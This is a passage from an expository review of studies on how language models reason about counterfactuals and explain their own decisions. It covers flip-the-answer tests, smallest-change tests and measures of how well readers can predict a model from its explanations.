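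The same six models got 90 to 93 per cent on IfQA, which asks for short answers to questions with a counterfactual assumption, and 77 to 86 per cent on CounterBench, which spells out the causal relations. They are evidently good at working out a definite answer from a supposed change. Setting out a long chain of consequences is harder for them, but how much harder is unclear because a quality rating can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct answers.

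Questions with definite answers also vary in difficulty. Suppose a plumber charges 20 an hour plus a fixed fee that the problem does not state, and a two-hour job cost 70. To find what the job would have cost if it had taken three hours, one must first infer from the actual bill that the fee is 30, and then calculate 60 + 30 = 90. Inferring the fee is the abduction step in Pearl's method. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares counterfactual questions that need this step with interventional ones that do not, using problems based on school mathematics. All eight models did worse on the counterfactual questions. GPT-4o scored 93.1 per cent on the interventional questions and 68.6 per cent on the counterfactual ones.

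### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

A model can also be asked what change to a question would have changed its own answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven models answer a question and then revise it so that their answer would change. Each model then answered its revised question in a new conversation. When judging whether a reviewer liked a film, six of the seven models gave the intended answer in 84 to 99 per cent of cases. On school mathematics problems, the seven models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

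In one problem, jelly beans bring a box of sweets to 2 pounds, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans are added, and gummy worms double the total. A Llama model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which gives (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. Working backward gives the right weight, since half of 25 is 12.5, subtracting 2 leaves 10.5, and a third of that is 3.5. The model also made a mistake working forward, answering 26 when given its revised problem afresh.

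One Mistral model's success rate on the mathematics problems was 0 per cent in a new conversation, but 86 per cent when it could still see its earlier answer and the request for a revision. In the second case, it had probably picked up the intended answer from the conversation instead of solving the problem.

Changing an answer is easy if the change to the input can be any size, so Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models could find the smallest change that would do it. Each of the three simplified tasks had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers ran each model on all of them, so they knew the nearest input that would get a different answer. The models used a person's age and education to judge whether they earned over $50,000, a house's size and rooms to judge whether it cost over $1.5 million, and four facts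 about a patient to judge whether they had heart disease.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the changes were far larger than necessary. To make a house cost over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46 per cent of cases.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse a model's answer, the models usually changed too little. The table gives the percentage of changes that succeeded.

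| Model | Income | House price | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50 | 15 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 19 | 19 |
| o3 | 50 | 40 | 32 |

On average, the models found the nearest input in only 15 per cent of cases. To find out why, Mayne and colleagues reworded the question 50 times for Llama on the income task. Of its failed changes, 91 per cent failed every time, so unstable answers were not the cause there. Difficulty in measuring distance could not explain everything either, since o3 and the DeepSeek models picked the closest of four houses at least 98 per cent of the time. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never tried to work out what it would decide about the changed house. Telling it to do so raised its success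 rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report much better results for larger models. They tested ten models on film reviews and on deciding whether a paragraph supports a statement. These are the percentages of revisions that reversed the model's answer, for the smallest and largest model in each family, by billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

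| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 70B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3 | 82 | 17 | 94 |
| Paragraph and statement | 22 | 87 | 53 | 94 |

Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. However, a model can pass this test without knowing anything particular about itself. If a review calls a film dull, anyone can tell that replacing "dull" with "engaging" will make it sound positive. A model has no comparable way to work out the exact floor area at which it would start to value a house above $1.5 million. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, but not how far each revision was from the smallest one that would have worked.

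A designer can avoid part of the problem by checking each explanation before showing it. The change the model proposes is too large but usually does alter the answer, so a program could start from the changed case and run the model on cases closer and closer to the original until the answer changes back. The last case before that would be a tested counterfactual, although a nearer one might exist elsewhere. The search would require several extra runs.

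### The same models in both directions

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, gave 13 models 445 pairs of tasks about short computer programs. In the forward task, the model predicts which lines of a program will run for a given input. In the inverse task, it changes the input so that a chosen part of the program that did not run the first time will run. Models that did well on one task did not reliably get both right, and larger models and those trained for reasoning were not always better. A forward answer must list exactly the right lines, but an inverse answer can be any input that reaches the chosen part, so the results do not show whether one direction is harder in itself.

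Results on the mathematics problems suggest a large gap. The forward tests in *Executable Counterfactuals* and the inverse test by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues have two models in common.

| Model | Forward, interventional | Forward, counterfactual | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1% | 82.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 75.3% | 60.7% | 3% |

Part of this gap comes from how the inverse test worked. The researchers set the new answer by adding a random number from 1 to 10 to the old one, which can require awkward quantities such as 3.5 pounds. They also asked for the answer without any working. But people who had to reverse a program's label for a wine showed a gap in the same direction, even though they had an explicit description of the program.

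### Whether a reader can predict the model

An explanation that contains no counterfactual may still be useful if a reader can draw counterfactuals from it. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to altered inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced two measures, generality and precision. An explanation is general if a reader can use it to predict answers to many other inputs, and precise if those predictions match the model's actual answers.

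Testers need to choose the altered inputs carefully. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, so a reader can't predict from it alone whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

This example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided the problem by using pairs of similar cases from existing datasets, such as two patients who differ in at most two facts. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs. Five other language models acted as readers. Each saw the model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible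 improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 per cent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations helped but left most of the readers' errors uncorrected. The gain was largest for predictions about diabetes (43 per cent) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6 per cent).

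In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that on principle it did not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Its answer looked like a good causal explanation, but it would lead a reader to the false counterfactual that the model would still let the car drive straight on if the sexes were swapped.

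The readers in such tests are usually language models because experiments with people are expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these artificial readers can predict the answer without using the explanation. High accuracy alone therefore does not show that an explanation helped, so it needs to be compared with accuracy when no explanation is given. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this comparison with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with statements of which features mattered most, and finds that the reasoning helps readers considerably more.

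### Ignorance of the world and ignorance of itself

A model that gives a poor account of a world without smartphones may lack knowledge of technology and society, or may have that knowledge and fail to connect it. The house price test instead measures whether a model can predict its own answers. A model can be quite wrong about what houses cost and still explain its answer correctly, as long as it reports the size at which that answer would change. Failure on the box of sweets question may simply be due to poor arithmetic.

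Researchers disagree about whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider could not work out. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was slightly better for every family of models. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other models, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

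Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models forward what-if questions about their own behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed some code in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 replies. The researchers then ask the model whether that renaming would have changed its reply. Training two Qwen models on such questions made them much better at answering new ones, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 was when it read the same conversation as an outside observer. The researchers also trained two smaller models on data about themselves and about each other. Each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself, which gives no sign of special self-knowledge.

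*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behaviour in a set of tests correlated only weakly with their measured behaviour (0.24), even though the models could see the exact questions. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19).

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes models trained to say whether removing a cue would change their answer, with labels taken from an earlier version of the model. The models' explanations tracked their own behaviour as it changed, even though the labels stayed fixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that a model may correctly predict its own behaviour by working out the answer it would give, without observing its own decision process. That matters for claims about introspection but much less for an applicant, because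 a model that reliably worked out its answer to the changed application would give the applicant a true counterfactual.

Karvonen and colleagues found that when a model was trained to explain itself more freely, its explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with specific, confident counterfactuals that were often false.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. GPT-5.5 keeps to a supposed change better than the other models in WhatIfBench, and the explanations of leading models mislead all five readers about half as often as those of the smallest models. Among the leading companies' models, however, the explanations of larger models are not clearly better at predicting behaviour. The studies of smallest changes tested older models. Mayne and colleagues tested nothing newer than o3, from April 2025, and Kalyvas and colleagues used the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which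 are no more recent. Current models may therefore succeed more often than these studies found.
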